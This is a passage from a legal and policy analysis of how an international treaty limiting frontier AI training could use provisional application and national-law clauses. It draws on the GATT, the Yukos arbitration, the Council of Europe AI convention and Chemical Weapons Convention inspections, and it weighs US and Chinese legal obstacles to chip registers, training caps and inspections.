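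Australia, by contrast, does not normally apply treaties provisionally. Its government usually presents a signed treaty to Parliament, where a committee reviews it before Australia takes binding action. If an AI treaty automatically applied from signature, Australia would have to delay signing or depart from its usual practice. The Arms Trade Treaty avoids this problem by letting each state decide whether to apply certain articles early. A similar option in an AI treaty would make it easier for Australia to sign, but it would also let other states sign without taking on early duties.

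### Which duties in the MIRI draft could start at signature

Some treaties let states apply their central prohibitions provisionally. The Convention on Cluster Munitions allows this for a state that has ratified it but for which it has not yet entered into force. This is practical because governments control their own armies and can use the option only after consenting to the treaty. Most of the MIRI draft's central prohibitions concern private companies, so its duties are easier to start early if governments can perform them themselves or already have the power to make companies cooperate.

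The states could open communication channels at signature, because each government would need only staff, secure equipment and agreed contact points. New START used existing crisis centres in Washington and Moscow. The states could also convene a preparatory version of the MIRI draft's technical body to settle how to count FLOP, what a chip declaration must contain and who pays for inspections. Later work depends on these rules, so agreeing on them early would save time after entry into force.

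The two governments could also promise not to obstruct each other's satellites and other remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to be able to verify compliance independently, and this promise would help them do so without requiring either country to admit foreign inspectors.

A chip register could start in stages, with governments declaring their own clusters first, then using export licences and supplier records to identify large private ones. The US government can already demand some information from companies under the Defense Production Act. The Biden administration used that law in 2023 to order developers to report large training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new president could try the same approach, though companies might challenge it in court.

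A complete register would probably need legislation. The MIRI draft's 16-H100 threshold is low enough to cover clusters owned by university departments, and few countries have systems for collecting the required reports. The register would also reveal commercially valuable information and possible targets for sabotage. New START dealt with a similar risk by applying confidentiality rules from signature. An AI treaty should also apply such rules from signature, before states exchange detailed lists.

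Advance notice of large training runs could rely on the same reporting powers, but the threshold would have to be high at first. A thousand H100s at half speed would reach the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in under six hours, so reporting every run above it would generate many notices. Starting at 10^24 FLOP would focus reporting on runs that the treaty would later prohibit. Companies would have to report their plans before training began, because a large cluster could pass that level within hours.

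Controls on chip exports could also start early, since many supplier countries already license exports of advanced chips. The draft's rule against sales to non-parties cannot work before entry into force, so the states could instead agree to place restrictions on sales to countries that are not applying the export rules provisionally. Enough supplier countries would have to join at the start, or buyers could turn to suppliers that had not joined.

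Bans on private training should wait for legislation. A government may be able to stop its own laboratories from starting a training run, but it needs legal authority to stop a company. No American statute clearly gives the president a general power to ban domestic private training. If the president applied the training cap provisionally without that power, any company that exceeded it would put the United States in breach.

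Moving chips into monitored facilities would also interfere with private property and existing contracts, and in the United States the government might have to pay compensation. Governments would need money for the facilities and legal authority for foreign inspectors to enter them. Legislatures should deal with these matters before the draft's 120-day deadline starts. If the negotiators copied the CFE agreement's rule on deadlines, the 120 days would start with provisional application, perhaps before legislatures had dealt with any of them.

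Limits on research need legislation for a different reason. They would restrict what people can study and publish, so researchers would need to know which work was illegal. In the United States, such limits would face First Amendment challenges. Before Congress passes a law, a president could restrict some government-funded research through the terms of its grants and contracts, but those terms would not cover most company research.

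China's government has broader administrative power over companies, so it might be able to begin more of these duties at signature than the US government could. China would have little reason to accept that imbalance. The two countries could avoid it by provisionally applying the same list of duties, as the United States and Russia did under New START, but the list would then be limited to duties both governments could carry out.

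### Easy exit and legislative approval

The main objection to provisional application is that it gives other states little assurance and lets governments avoid their legislatures. Iran's eight days of notice support the first point. The deep-seabed agreement supports the second, because it shows that a president can take part in a treaty for years without Senate approval. The International Law Commission warned that provisional application is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures", but its Guide cannot stop a government from using it that way.

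The objection is much stronger against an early training cap than against an early register. A state that stopped applying a cap could lawfully begin a previously prohibited training run at once. A state that left a register would stop providing new information, but the others would keep what they had already received and could treat the departure as a warning that something had changed. The information they held would lose value as companies bought and moved chips, much as the IAEA's knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production became less complete after 2021.

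A longer notice period of sixty days would give the other states time to convene an emergency meeting, increase intelligence collection, and perhaps restrict chip exports. It would not physically prevent a training run, and a government that had decided to cheat might give no notice at all. Longer notice also worsens the problem of democratic approval, because the state stays bound for longer by a commitment its legislature never accepted. This is a good reason to keep the notice period well below the twelve months that the MIRI draft requires for full withdrawal.

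Applying only part of the treaty helps with both problems. Legislators have less to object to if the early duties mainly require governments to exchange information, and a sudden exit does less damage. But frontier developers can keep training larger models until the rest of the treaty applies. States that consider this risk urgent may find a register and a few communication channels inadequate.

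A time limit keeps provisional application from becoming permanent by default. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. The CFE states chose a limit of 120 days because only a few ratifications were missing. Twelve months would be more realistic for an AI treaty, since even New START took ten months to enter into force. Renewal should require each state's agreement, although a single refusal could then disrupt the arrangement.

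Legislatures could also approve provisional application in advance. This would answer the democratic objection but lose some of the speed advantage, since governments would have to wait for a vote. In the United States, an ordinary law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, compared with 67 for a treaty if every senator votes. The same law could give the government power to collect chip data, inspect companies and enforce a training cap. With those powers, the United States could apply much more of the treaty while other countries were still ratifying.

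## Exempting national legislation that already exists

A government that cannot change its laws quickly can still accept a treaty at once if the treaty exempts the laws that conflict with it. An existing-legislation clause exempts laws in force on a set date. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade used one for almost fifty years. Other national-law clauses have no date, so they can also cover laws that a state passes later. The Energy Charter Treaty included a clause of this kind, and the clause's meaning became the subject of a 50-billion-dollar dispute.

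### Why Article 27 allows it

A treaty can exempt existing national legislation without conflicting with Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which only bars a state from using its domestic law to justify failing to meet its treaty obligations. For example, a treaty might require states to admit inspectors unless legislation in force on 1 January 2027 forbids it. A state with such legislation can turn the inspectors away without breaching the treaty, because it never agreed to admit them.

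The International Law Commission took this approach to provisional application in its 2021 Guide. Guideline 12 preserves states' right to agree on "limitations deriving from the internal law of States". These limits may concern the content of the duties or the procedure for accepting them. States do not need a separate agreement on the limits, but the treaty or other agreement that starts provisional application must make them "sufficiently clear".

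The sample clauses that the International Law Commission collected differ in how much national law they protect. A 1998 agreement between the Netherlands and Ukraine on technical cooperation applied from signature unless it contradicted "existing legislation". A 1997 air transport agreement between Spain and El Salvador yielded to any conflicting law of either country, not only laws that already existed. The 2004 agreement between the United States and the Marshall Islands on stopping suspect ships also required each side to tell the other immediately about any constraint on provisional application and any change to that constraint.

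### The GATT's temporary exemption

In 1947, 23 governments finished negotiating the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which cut tariffs and set rules for trade in goods. They were also drafting a charter for an International Trade Organization that would absorb the GATT. *70th Anniversary of the GATT* (Santana, 2017) describes the agreement as a temporary way to start the tariff cuts while work on the charter continued.

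Eight of the governments, including the United States, Britain and France, agreed to apply the GATT provisionally from 1 January 1948. Under their Protocol of Provisional Application, dated 30 October 1947, Parts I and III of the GATT applied in full. Part I contained the tariff cuts and required each government to extend any trade advantage it gave one country to all the others. Part II, which contained most of the remaining rules, such as limits on import quotas and on discriminatory taxes, applied only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation".

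The WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, a guide to how governments and dispute panels interpreted the Protocol, gives the reasons for the exemption. Several delegations had warned that full entry into force might take a long time, and the negotiators wanted to show early results. Requiring governments to change their laws first would have delayed their acceptance of the agreement, and passing new laws might have prejudged the outcome of the charter talks. The exemption was especially useful to the US president, who could cut tariffs under an existing statute but needed Congress to change other trade laws.

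The Protocol did not define "existing legislation", so the GATT's members had to define it later. In August 1949 their chairman ruled that the cut-off date was 30 October 1947, the date of the Protocol, even for governments that signed it later. A country that joined the GATT under a separate protocol had that protocol's date as its cut-off. The members thought an earlier date might discourage countries from joining, because a country might then have to change laws it had passed before finishing its negotiations.

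The members also decided in 1949 that the exemption covered only mandatory legislation, which "imposes on the executive authority requirements which cannot be modified by executive action". When Brazil asked whether this included measures a government took under a general authorisation from its legislature, the chairman thought it did not. But Brazil could keep a 1945 law that taxed imports more heavily than domestic goods, because only its Congress could change the rates.

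Governments repeatedly failed the mandatory-law test. Norway defended its seasonal limits on imported apples and pears by citing a 1934 act that allowed the King to ban imports. A panel rejected this defence in 1989 because the act did not require him to ban anything. Thailand lost a case about cigarettes the next year for a similar reason. Its Tobacco Act prohibited imports without a licence, but officials could grant licences.

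A few governments disputed the test itself. West Germany argued in the 1950s that its agricultural marketing laws qualified even if they were not mandatory. Other members replied that if any action under an existing law were exempt, most governments could restrict imports as they liked and Part II would have no binding force. In 1959 they gave West Germany a waiver to keep certain restrictions, but it continued to claim that the exemption covered them.

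In 1949 the members accepted that a state could amend an exempt law without losing the exemption, provided the change did not make the law's conflict with the GATT worse. A dispute over American copyright law later tested this rule. Since 1891, the law's "manufacturing clause" had protected American printers by restricting imports of certain books by American authors. In 1976 Congress set the clause to expire on 1 July 1982, but less than two weeks after that date it postponed the expiry.

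A panel ruled in 1984 that the GATT's exemption was a "one-way street". Once a state had moved towards compliance, it could not move back, even to its 1947 position. The European Communities had reasonably treated the expiry date set in 1976 as a change of policy, so postponing it was a step backwards, even though it left the United States no further from the GATT's rules than it had been in 1947.

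The members had no duty to tell each other which laws they considered exempt. When the GATT asked in 1955, thirteen governments replied, and about half said they had such laws. The answers did not bind them. In the apples case, Norway relied on laws it had not mentioned, as the panel noted. A party claiming the exemption had to prove that it applied. The United States failed to do so in 1992, when it tried to defend state laws on beer and wine distribution.

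The temporary arrangement lasted because the International Trade Organization, which was meant to replace it, was never established. The Truman administration gave up seeking congressional approval for the organization in 1950, and other governments had been waiting for the United States to act. In 1955 the GATT's members agreed that a state could accept the agreement definitively and still keep its exemption for existing legislation, but almost none did. Members could leave on sixty days' notice, but only four governments gave notice, all between 1950 and 1953.

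The general exemption lasted until 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the arrangement and its members definitively accepted a new version of the GATT without it. But the United States negotiated a special exemption for the Jones Act of 1920, which requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be American-built. This exemption does not name the Act, but covers mandatory laws of this kind that a member enacted before joining the original GATT, as long as no amendment makes them less compatible with its rules.

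Under the shipping exemption, the United States must report shipbuilding figures each year, and other members may impose proportionate restrictions on American-built ships. WTO members must also regularly review whether the reasons for the exemption still apply. They have held repeated reviews without ending it, because the text sets no expiry date.

### Russia, Yukos and the Energy Charter Treaty

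The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investors in the energy sector and lets them bring claims against states before international arbitrators. Under Article 45, signatories agreed to apply the treaty provisionally if this was "not inconsistent with" their "constitution, laws or regulations". The article had no cut-off date and did not require states to list the laws they were relying on. A state could avoid provisional application altogether by making a declaration when it signed. Russia signed without making a declaration and never ratified. It applied the treaty provisionally until it gave notice in 2009 that it would not join.

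From 2003 the Russian authorities pursued Yukos, then the country's largest oil company, for billions of dollars in alleged unpaid taxes, and it went bankrupt in August 2006. Three companies that had owned shares in Yukos began arbitration in 2004, claiming that Russia had expropriated their investments. Russia replied that the arbitrators had no authority to hear the case. It argued that signing the treaty had not committed it to arbitrate, because Article 26, which provides for arbitration, was inconsistent with Russian law.

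The shareholders and Russia disagreed about what had to be inconsistent with national law. The shareholders proposed an all-or-nothing reading, under which the only question was whether Russian law allowed the government to apply treaties provisionally. If it did, the whole treaty applied, including any articles that conflicted with other Russian laws. Russia proposed a provision-by-provision reading, under which an article applied only if it was compatible with Russian law.

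Both readings had some support in the text. Article 45 referred to "such provisional application", which could mean applying the whole treaty, but it also said "to the extent", which suggests that some parts might apply while others did not. The arbitrators chose the all-or-nothing reading in 2009. They relied partly on the principle in Article 27 and did not want a signatory to escape its duties by pointing to its own laws. This reasoning is questionable, because states are free to write such an exemption into a treaty and the issue was whether they had done so in Article 45.

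On 18 July 2014 the arbitrators ordered Russia to pay the three companies a total of about 50 billion dollars. They concluded that Russia had used tax measures to bankrupt Yukos, acquire its assets and remove its chairman, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, as a potential political rival to President Putin. Because the arbitration had taken place in The Hague, Russia could ask the Dutch courts to set the awards aside.

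The district court in The Hague did so in April 2016. It adopted the provision-by-provision reading and thought Article 26 could conflict with Russian law even if no Russian law prohibited arbitration. It was enough that Russian law provided no basis for arbitrating a dispute of this kind.

The Hague Court of Appeal reversed this decision in February 2020 and adopted a reading between the other two. It held that Article 45 exempted a treaty provision only if national law prohibited the provisional application of that type of provision, not merely because the provision conflicted with an ordinary national law. For example, a state's law might allow provisional application in general but prohibit it for articles on taxation.

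The Court of Appeal also found that Russia would lose even on its own reading of the treaty. Russian laws on foreign investment from 1991 and 1999 expressly provided for international arbitration. When the Russian government asked parliament to ratify the treaty in 1996, it identified no problem with the arbitration article in its explanatory note. Russia also argued that only parliament could approve treaty provisions that changed federal law, but the court found that Russian law allowed the government to apply them provisionally before any such approval.

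In November 2021 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) said the Court of Appeal's reading appeared to be correct, but it did not settle the matter. The court noted that the arbitrators, the district court and the Court of Appeal had each read the clause differently. The judges would have had to consider asking the Court of Justice of the European Union if the answer had affected the outcome, but Russia's case also failed on the provision-by-provision reading. The words "not inconsistent with" require the absence of a conflict, so national law does not have to contain a matching rule.

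The Supreme Court sent back only Russia's claim that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that claim in February 2024, and the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025. *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling* (Wilts, 2025) reports that the fraud claim failed because Russia had raised it too late. The last ruling therefore added nothing about the meaning of Article 45.

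The shareholders still have to collect the money, which now exceeds 65 billion dollars with interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025). Russia continues to contest enforcement abroad. In a case brought to the UK Supreme Court, it argues that a foreign court's findings should not prevent it from claiming state immunity in Britain.

### Two clauses for an AI treaty

An open-ended clause modelled on the Energy Charter Treaty could be a single sentence:

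> Each state shall carry out its duties under this Agreement to the extent that they are not inconsistent with its national law.

A limited clause needs more detail:

> A state need not carry out a duty, other than the training cap, where a statute listed in the Annex requires it to act otherwise. A state may list a statute only before signing, and only if the statute was in force on the day negotiations opened. It must identify the conflicting duty and show that its government has no power to comply. A state may amend a listed statute but may not increase the conflict, and once it has reduced the conflict, it may not restore it. Each exemption ends eighteen months after this Agreement first applies to the state, whether provisionally or in full. An independent panel shall decide disputes about this article within thirty days, and the state claiming an exemption must prove that it applies.

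Like the GATT, the limited clause keeps the most important duties outside the exemption. Its eighteen-month period matches the time Congress took to pass the implementing act for the Chemical Weapons Convention after the treaty became binding on the United States. The cut-off date is earlier than the GATT's because negotiations on AI might last a year or more, and companies could use that time to lobby for laws that protect them from the treaty.

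Suppose a country's trade secrets law prohibits anyone from showing a company's confidential technical information to foreign inspectors. Under the open-ended clause, whether inspectors could see the information would depend on the question that divided the Dutch courts. On the provision-by-provision reading, the state could withhold it for as long as it kept the law, but on the Court of Appeal's reading, the inspectors would be entitled to it because the law does not deal with provisional application.

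Under the limited clause, the state could list the law and withhold the protected information for up to eighteen months. It would still have to let the inspectors in to count chips or check seals, since those tasks need not reveal trade secrets. Other governments would know about the gap before they signed and could ask for other evidence in the meantime, such as electricity records.

Many secrecy laws would not qualify for the list because they allow exceptions. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorises the disclosure. American officials might be able to authorise disclosure to treaty inspectors by regulation, if an existing statute gave them the power. China's Data Security Law prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval.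 Even if that covered treaty inspectors, the Chinese government could approve the disclosure.

A few months after its government signs, a legislature might prohibit officials from forcing domestic companies to disclose their chip clusters. Because the open-ended clause has no cut-off date, the state could claim that the new law had reduced its duties. The Yukos case gives this claim some support, since the Dutch courts considered a Russian law from 1999, five years after Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty. But that law counted against Russia, and the courts did not have to decide whether a state could use a later law to escape a duty.

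Other governments would reply that a state does not perform a treaty in good faith if it passes a law to avoid its treaty obligations. Their argument would be strong, but a court or tribunal would have to accept it. Under the limited clause, the new law would immediately fail to qualify for the exemption because it was not in force on the cut-off date. If the legislature instead added the same protection to a listed statute, the amendment would not qualify because it would increase the statute's conflict with the treaty.

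Many countries let a minister decide whether to license exports of advanced chips. A government might approve a sale that the treaty prohibits and claim that its licensing law was exempt. That claim should fail under either clause, because the law allowed the minister to refuse the licence and so did not conflict with the treaty. GATT panels rejected this kind of argument from Norway and Thailand, and the Dutch Supreme Court's reading of "not inconsistent" leads to the same result.

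The limited clause would exclude the licensing law in advance, whereas the open-ended clause would let the government argue about it after the chips had left. Some licensing laws are harder to classify. If a law requires the minister to approve every applicant who meets certain conditions, the minister may have no power to refuse them. A state could list that law, but only for those applicants.

Neither clause would help a government that lacks the power to enforce a duty. A US president, for example, probably could not enforce a ban on private training runs without a new statute. The lack of such a statute does not conflict with a training cap, so under the Dutch Supreme Court's reading the United States would still be bound. Only the district court's 2016 approach, which the higher courts rejected, might have excused it. States therefore need implementing legislation, or a later start date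 for the duty, even if the treaty exempts all their existing laws.

### Which drafting choices matter most

No court or panel has applied an existing-legislation clause to AI, so any ranking of these choices is an inference from the trade and energy cases. Those cases suggest that the cut-off date and the expiry date matter most, because judges cannot easily supply them later. The GATT's members and panels developed the mandatory-law test, the burden of proof and the one-way rule from a clause that mentioned none of them. They could also decide which date "existing" referred to, but they had no basis for ending an exemption to which the Protocol gave no end date.

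The cut-off date should normally be the same for every state, including those that join later. If the cut-off were each state's accession date, as it usually was under the GATT, a state could stay out, pass laws to protect its developers and then join with those laws exempt. A common date would make joining harder for some states, as the GATT's members feared. To help them, the parties could approve extra listings individually, with the same eighteen-month limit.

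An expiry date forces a state to decide but does not guarantee that it will comply. The Senate, for example, did not act by the deadline in the deep-seabed agreement. A state whose exemption ends before its legislature has changed the law must breach the AI treaty, leave it or ask for more time. If that state were the United States or China, the other parties would be under pressure to grant an extension. Any extension should require them to vote for it openly, because the WTO's reviews of the shipping exemption show how easily an exemption continues when nobody has to renew it.

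Even in eighteen months, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every four months. This is a good reason to exclude the training cap from the exemption. The exclusion would cause governments little difficulty, because few countries have a law that requires them to permit large training runs. Some may have constitutional objections to the cap, but they could not resolve those within eighteen months anyway.

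The mandatory-law test is also valuable and easy to include. Norway and Thailand both lost under it, and it would prevent governments from treating a law that leaves them discretion as a legal obstacle. Its weakness is that whether a law counts as mandatory can depend on the country's constitution. In the 1992 case about beer and wine, the panel noted that GATT rules were part of US federal law and generally overrode state laws. Under *Medellín*, an AI agreement might not override state laws unless Congress passed a law giving it that effect. The United States might therefore have a better case for listing a state law on AI than it had for its state liquor laws.

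The strongest argument against advance listing is that it takes time. The GATT's negotiators avoided a long examination of each other's laws, which helped them start the tariff cuts within months. Government lawyers might also list every doubtful statute as a precaution, and a long annex could discourage other states from signing. Arguing over each entry could delay the treaty more than passing new laws would. But a hidden exemption could do more damage to an AI treaty than to a trade agreement. An unexpected import tax reduces the value of a tariff cut, but other countries can respond with tariffs of their own. If an unexpected secrecy law prevented inspectors from finding a large chip cluster, other states might not learn what they had missed.

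Listing also makes the treaty less dependent on dispute rulings, which often come too late. From 1958, Norway based its import licensing on the 1934 act, but the panel did not reject that defence until 1989. Under the GATT, the losing government could also block adoption of a panel's report. The Yukos shareholders began their case in 2004 and did not get a final Dutch ruling until 2025. A frontier developer could complete many training runs in either period.

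A thirty-day panel would be much faster, but the United States and China might refuse to let outsiders interpret their laws. The MIRI draft's consensus-based Executive Council would be a poor substitute, because either government could block a decision against itself. If they rejected an independent panel, the list and the cut-off date would become more important, because any government can check whether a statute is listed and when it took effect without waiting for a ruling. Governments could still dispute whether a listed statute prevents compliance, but they would all have seen the statute before signing.

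## Making treaty duties depend on national law permanently

The limited clause proposed above covers a short list of old statutes and expires after eighteen months. Many treaties contain national-law clauses that never expire. These let a government ratify without promising anything that its courts or legislature might refuse, but they can also let it decide from year to year how much it is obliged to do.

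### Four clauses that are easy to confuse

Suppose an AI treaty requires each state to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. Negotiators could qualify that duty in four ways, which differ in what the other states could enforce.

The mildest way to tie a treaty duty to national law is to require each state to legislate "in accordance with its constitutional processes", the phrase in Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The state can choose how to make the law, but the law must still achieve everything the treaty requires. If Congress rejected a bill to admit the treaty's inspectors, the United States would breach the treaty once it turned them away.

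A duty that applies "subject to national law" is limited from the start. The UN's 1988 convention on drug trafficking requires states to make possession for personal use a crime, but subject to their constitutional principles and the basic concepts of their legal systems. In 2009 Argentina's Supreme Court ruled that punishing adults for possessing a little cannabis for private use was unconstitutional. Argentina could cite the clause in response to any complaint. Constitutions are hard to change, but if a clause defers to ordinary legislation, a state can shrink its duty by passing a statute.

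A federal clause deals with countries whose national government shares power with states or provinces. Under the World Heritage Convention of 1972, a federal government must carry out the provisions that its own legislature has the power to implement. For provisions that fall to its states or provinces, it need only inform them and recommend adoption. Other treaties do not allow this. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights extends to all parts of federal states "without any limitations or exceptions".

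A national security exclusion removes certain activities from the treaty. The United States has one in its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which took effect in 2009 and lets it keep inspectors away from activities of direct national security significance. Other countries could tolerate this because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so the inspectors were not there to prove that it had none. Under an AI treaty, inspectors would be trying to show that neither the United States nor China was secretly training a prohibited model, and military data centres would be among the first places they would want to see.

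The wording also determines whether anyone can review a claim of national security. The GATT lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its security in war or another international emergency. Russia argued that this left the decision entirely to the state. A World Trade Organization panel disagreed in 2019 and checked whether an emergency existed, although it gave Russia wide latitude to decide what was necessary. An exclusion that didn't require war or another emergency would give a panel less to check.

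### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI defers to national governments throughout. Article 1 requires each party to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a state may rely on laws it already has. It may also adjust those measures to the severity and likelihood of harm. Article 6 lets parties apply the convention's principles in ways that suit their own legal systems, and Article 14 requires the remedies they offer people harmed by AI to be consistent with those systems. Article 16 requires each state to assess whether to ban certain uses of AI, but only those it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

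Article 3 of the text published by the Council of Europe requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". For all other private activity, a party must address the risks "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention. It files a declaration stating whether it will apply the main chapters to companies or take other appropriate measures, and it can amend the declaration at any time. A party that chooses other measures must still address the risks from companies, but it largely sets its own rules for doing so.

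Article 3 also excuses parties from applying the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A separate federal clause lets countries such as the United States limit what they promise on behalf of their states, provided the central government applies the convention itself.

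Under Article 3, the convention normally does not apply while a company trains a model, which is the stage a training cap would regulate. Once the company sells the model to the public, the rules that apply depend on the home state's declaration. If a welfare office uses the model to assess claims, the convention applies in full. If an intelligence agency uses it to protect national security, the government may choose not to apply the convention, and if the army uses it for defence, the convention does not apply.

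These choices came out of hard bargaining. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), written for the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank, reconstructs the negotiations from interviews. The United States insisted that it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI. Congress was still debating how to regulate companies, and the Biden administration could not promise more than existing law allowed. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. The EU wanted the convention to cover companies unless a state opted out, but settled for requiring each state to declare its approach.

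The EU and the United States swapped positions on national security. The EU's member states had just excluded security uses from the EU's AI Act, so the European Commission had no mandate to include them. American officials wanted them included, partly because that would make it harder for governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, to join. That reasoning would not suit a treaty on frontier AI, which needs China as a party.

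Hoxtell concludes that the exemptions for most private activity and for national security will probably limit the convention's effectiveness. States may apply its broad principles very differently, and harmful uses may fall outside it. But he thinks its flexibility could help it last, as it helped the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, and could attract countries with little AI regulation of their own. Companies took less part in the negotiations once it was clear that the convention would put no new direct obligations on them, and their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft.

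The United States, Britain, Japan and Canada asked for the flexibility and all signed, which supports the case for deference. None of them had ratified by late October 2026, though two years is a short time for ratification. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, and a change of government explains much of the American delay. The EU, the only party to ratify, had asked for stricter rules on companies and could comply by applying the AI Act. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces the proposed decision on EU ratification, which provides for the EU to implement the convention exclusively through its own law.

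### How the United States carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter text, but American law weakened it. Any party can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another party's territory where it suspects a violation. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and the Convention's Executive Council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters vote.

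The act that Congress passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny an inspection of any American facility if it "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". Nothing in the Convention gives a state that power. A president who used it would put the United States in breach, and the other parties could protest, but the inspectors would still be kept out.

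The second restriction bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad, although the Convention allows them to use approved laboratories in other countries. When the Senate consented to ratification in April 1997, it required the president to certify that no such sample would leave the country for analysis, and the 1998 Act repeated the ban. Chemical companies feared that a foreign laboratory could learn their trade secrets. Approved American laboratories can still analyse the samples, but other governments would have to trust a laboratory in the country they suspect.

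The Senate also required a search warrant whenever an owner refused entry. A judge can grant an administrative warrant for a routine visit on the basis of a neutral inspection plan, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause. That could be a serious obstacle, because the accusing state may have only a suspicion, or intelligence that it will not show to an American judge.

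The American restrictions have done little visible damage in practice. International inspectors began visiting American commercial plants in 2000, after the Commerce Department issued its regulations, and routine visits have continued since. No president is known to have used the power to refuse an inspection. But by 2025 no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody had tested the restrictions where they matter most. American law may explain the lack of requests, but fear of a failed search or of retaliation could explain it just as well.

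The MIRI draft would give the United States and China a stronger veto than the one Congress created. Scher and colleagues model the draft's challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention and require access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, must first approve each inspection, so either country could block one on its own territory by voting no, without breaching the treaty. Each would still have its own intelligence services. Inspectors would continuously monitor declared data centres without a Council vote, so the veto would matter at undeclared sites, where a secret project is most likely.

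The draft also has a version of the sample ban. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training facility, although the technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after a monitored run. Other states would know about this limit when they signed, whereas the Senate and Congress imposed the American limits on chemical inspections years after the Convention's text was final.

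### The laws that an AI treaty would meet

The US Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. Congress can change a statute that conflicts with an AI treaty, but no statute can remove the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, the Fifth Amendment's protection of property or the First Amendment's protection of speech.

The limits on searches are manageable at declared sites. Officials normally need a warrant to inspect a business that refuses them entry, but an administrative warrant is enough. Closely regulated industries are an exception, though in 2015 the Supreme Court counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. Congress could require a licence for every large AI data centre and make inspections a condition of the licence. A court might not accept data centres as a fifth such industry, so the law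 should also provide for warrants, which a judge can issue within hours. Undeclared buildings are again the hard case, because the judge would want evidence.

Restrictions on research are legally much weaker. The MIRI draft would ban some AI research and prohibit states from assisting it through funding, teaching or publication. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. They acknowledge that it is still unsettled whether the Act's rule is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled. A similar rule for machine learning would be harder to defend, since it would affect a large, open field with many harmless uses. Courts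 would probably accept a ban on running certain experiments more readily than a ban on writing about them.

State AI laws should cause less trouble. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315. All three require frontier developers to assess and reduce severe risks and to publish a safety framework. Illinois also requires outside evaluation of models, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used it. A company could comply with all three laws and with a training cap. A conflict would be more likely if a state required a company to publish something that the treaty treated as confidential.

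Congress could settle such conflicts by overriding state law, but it would have to do so explicitly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the chemical weapons act against a woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox. The Supreme Court held that the act did not cover such a local crime, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to intrude on ordinary state policing.

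The United States would hardly need a federal clause, since Congress can regulate commercial data centres throughout the country. But a badly written clause that excused state governments could keep state-owned computing clusters off the chip register. California's S.B. 53, for example, calls for plans for a public cluster named CalCompute. Congress can apply general rules to state-owned facilities, so there is no good reason to excuse them.

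American policy is also changing quickly. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace burdensome state AI laws with a light national framework, according to CSIS. If a treaty required countries to regulate developers only "subject to national law", passing that framework could reduce America's treaty duties without negotiation. Executive rules can change even faster. CSIS reports that on 12 June the federal government issued an export control directive barring non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A directive like that would keep Chinese inspectors away from the models they had to check, unless the executive granted them an exception.

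In China, the main obstacles are secrecy and security rules. The state secrets law, which China revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence. Companies also need a security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Under the Foreign Relations Law of 2023, carrying out a treaty must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. This condition resembles the American president's power to refuse chemical inspections.

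Chinese officials can usually approve an exception to these rules, so the legal obstacle is smaller than the political one. A "subject to national law" clause would therefore bind the two countries unequally. American courts might stop a president from carrying out a duty he wanted to perform, while the Chinese government would in practice decide for itself whether its law prevented it from keeping its promise. American negotiators would have good reason to doubt that the two countries had accepted the same duty, though their Chinese counterparts could point to the president's own power to refuse inspections.

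### One duty under each clause: moving the chips

The MIRI draft would require chip clusters to be in monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could force owners to sell their chips under the Fifth Amendment, which allows it to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. They also propose milder options, such as buying chips from willing owners or subsidising electricity for those who move their chips.

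Suppose a company owns 1,000 H100s and refuses to move them. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so this cluster would have cost roughly $31 million. The government would owe the cluster's market value on the date the government bought it, but normally not the company's lost profits. A treaty that banned large training runs might lower the price of chips, but American courts usually ignore changes in value that the government's own project causes, so the company would argue for the price before the treaty.

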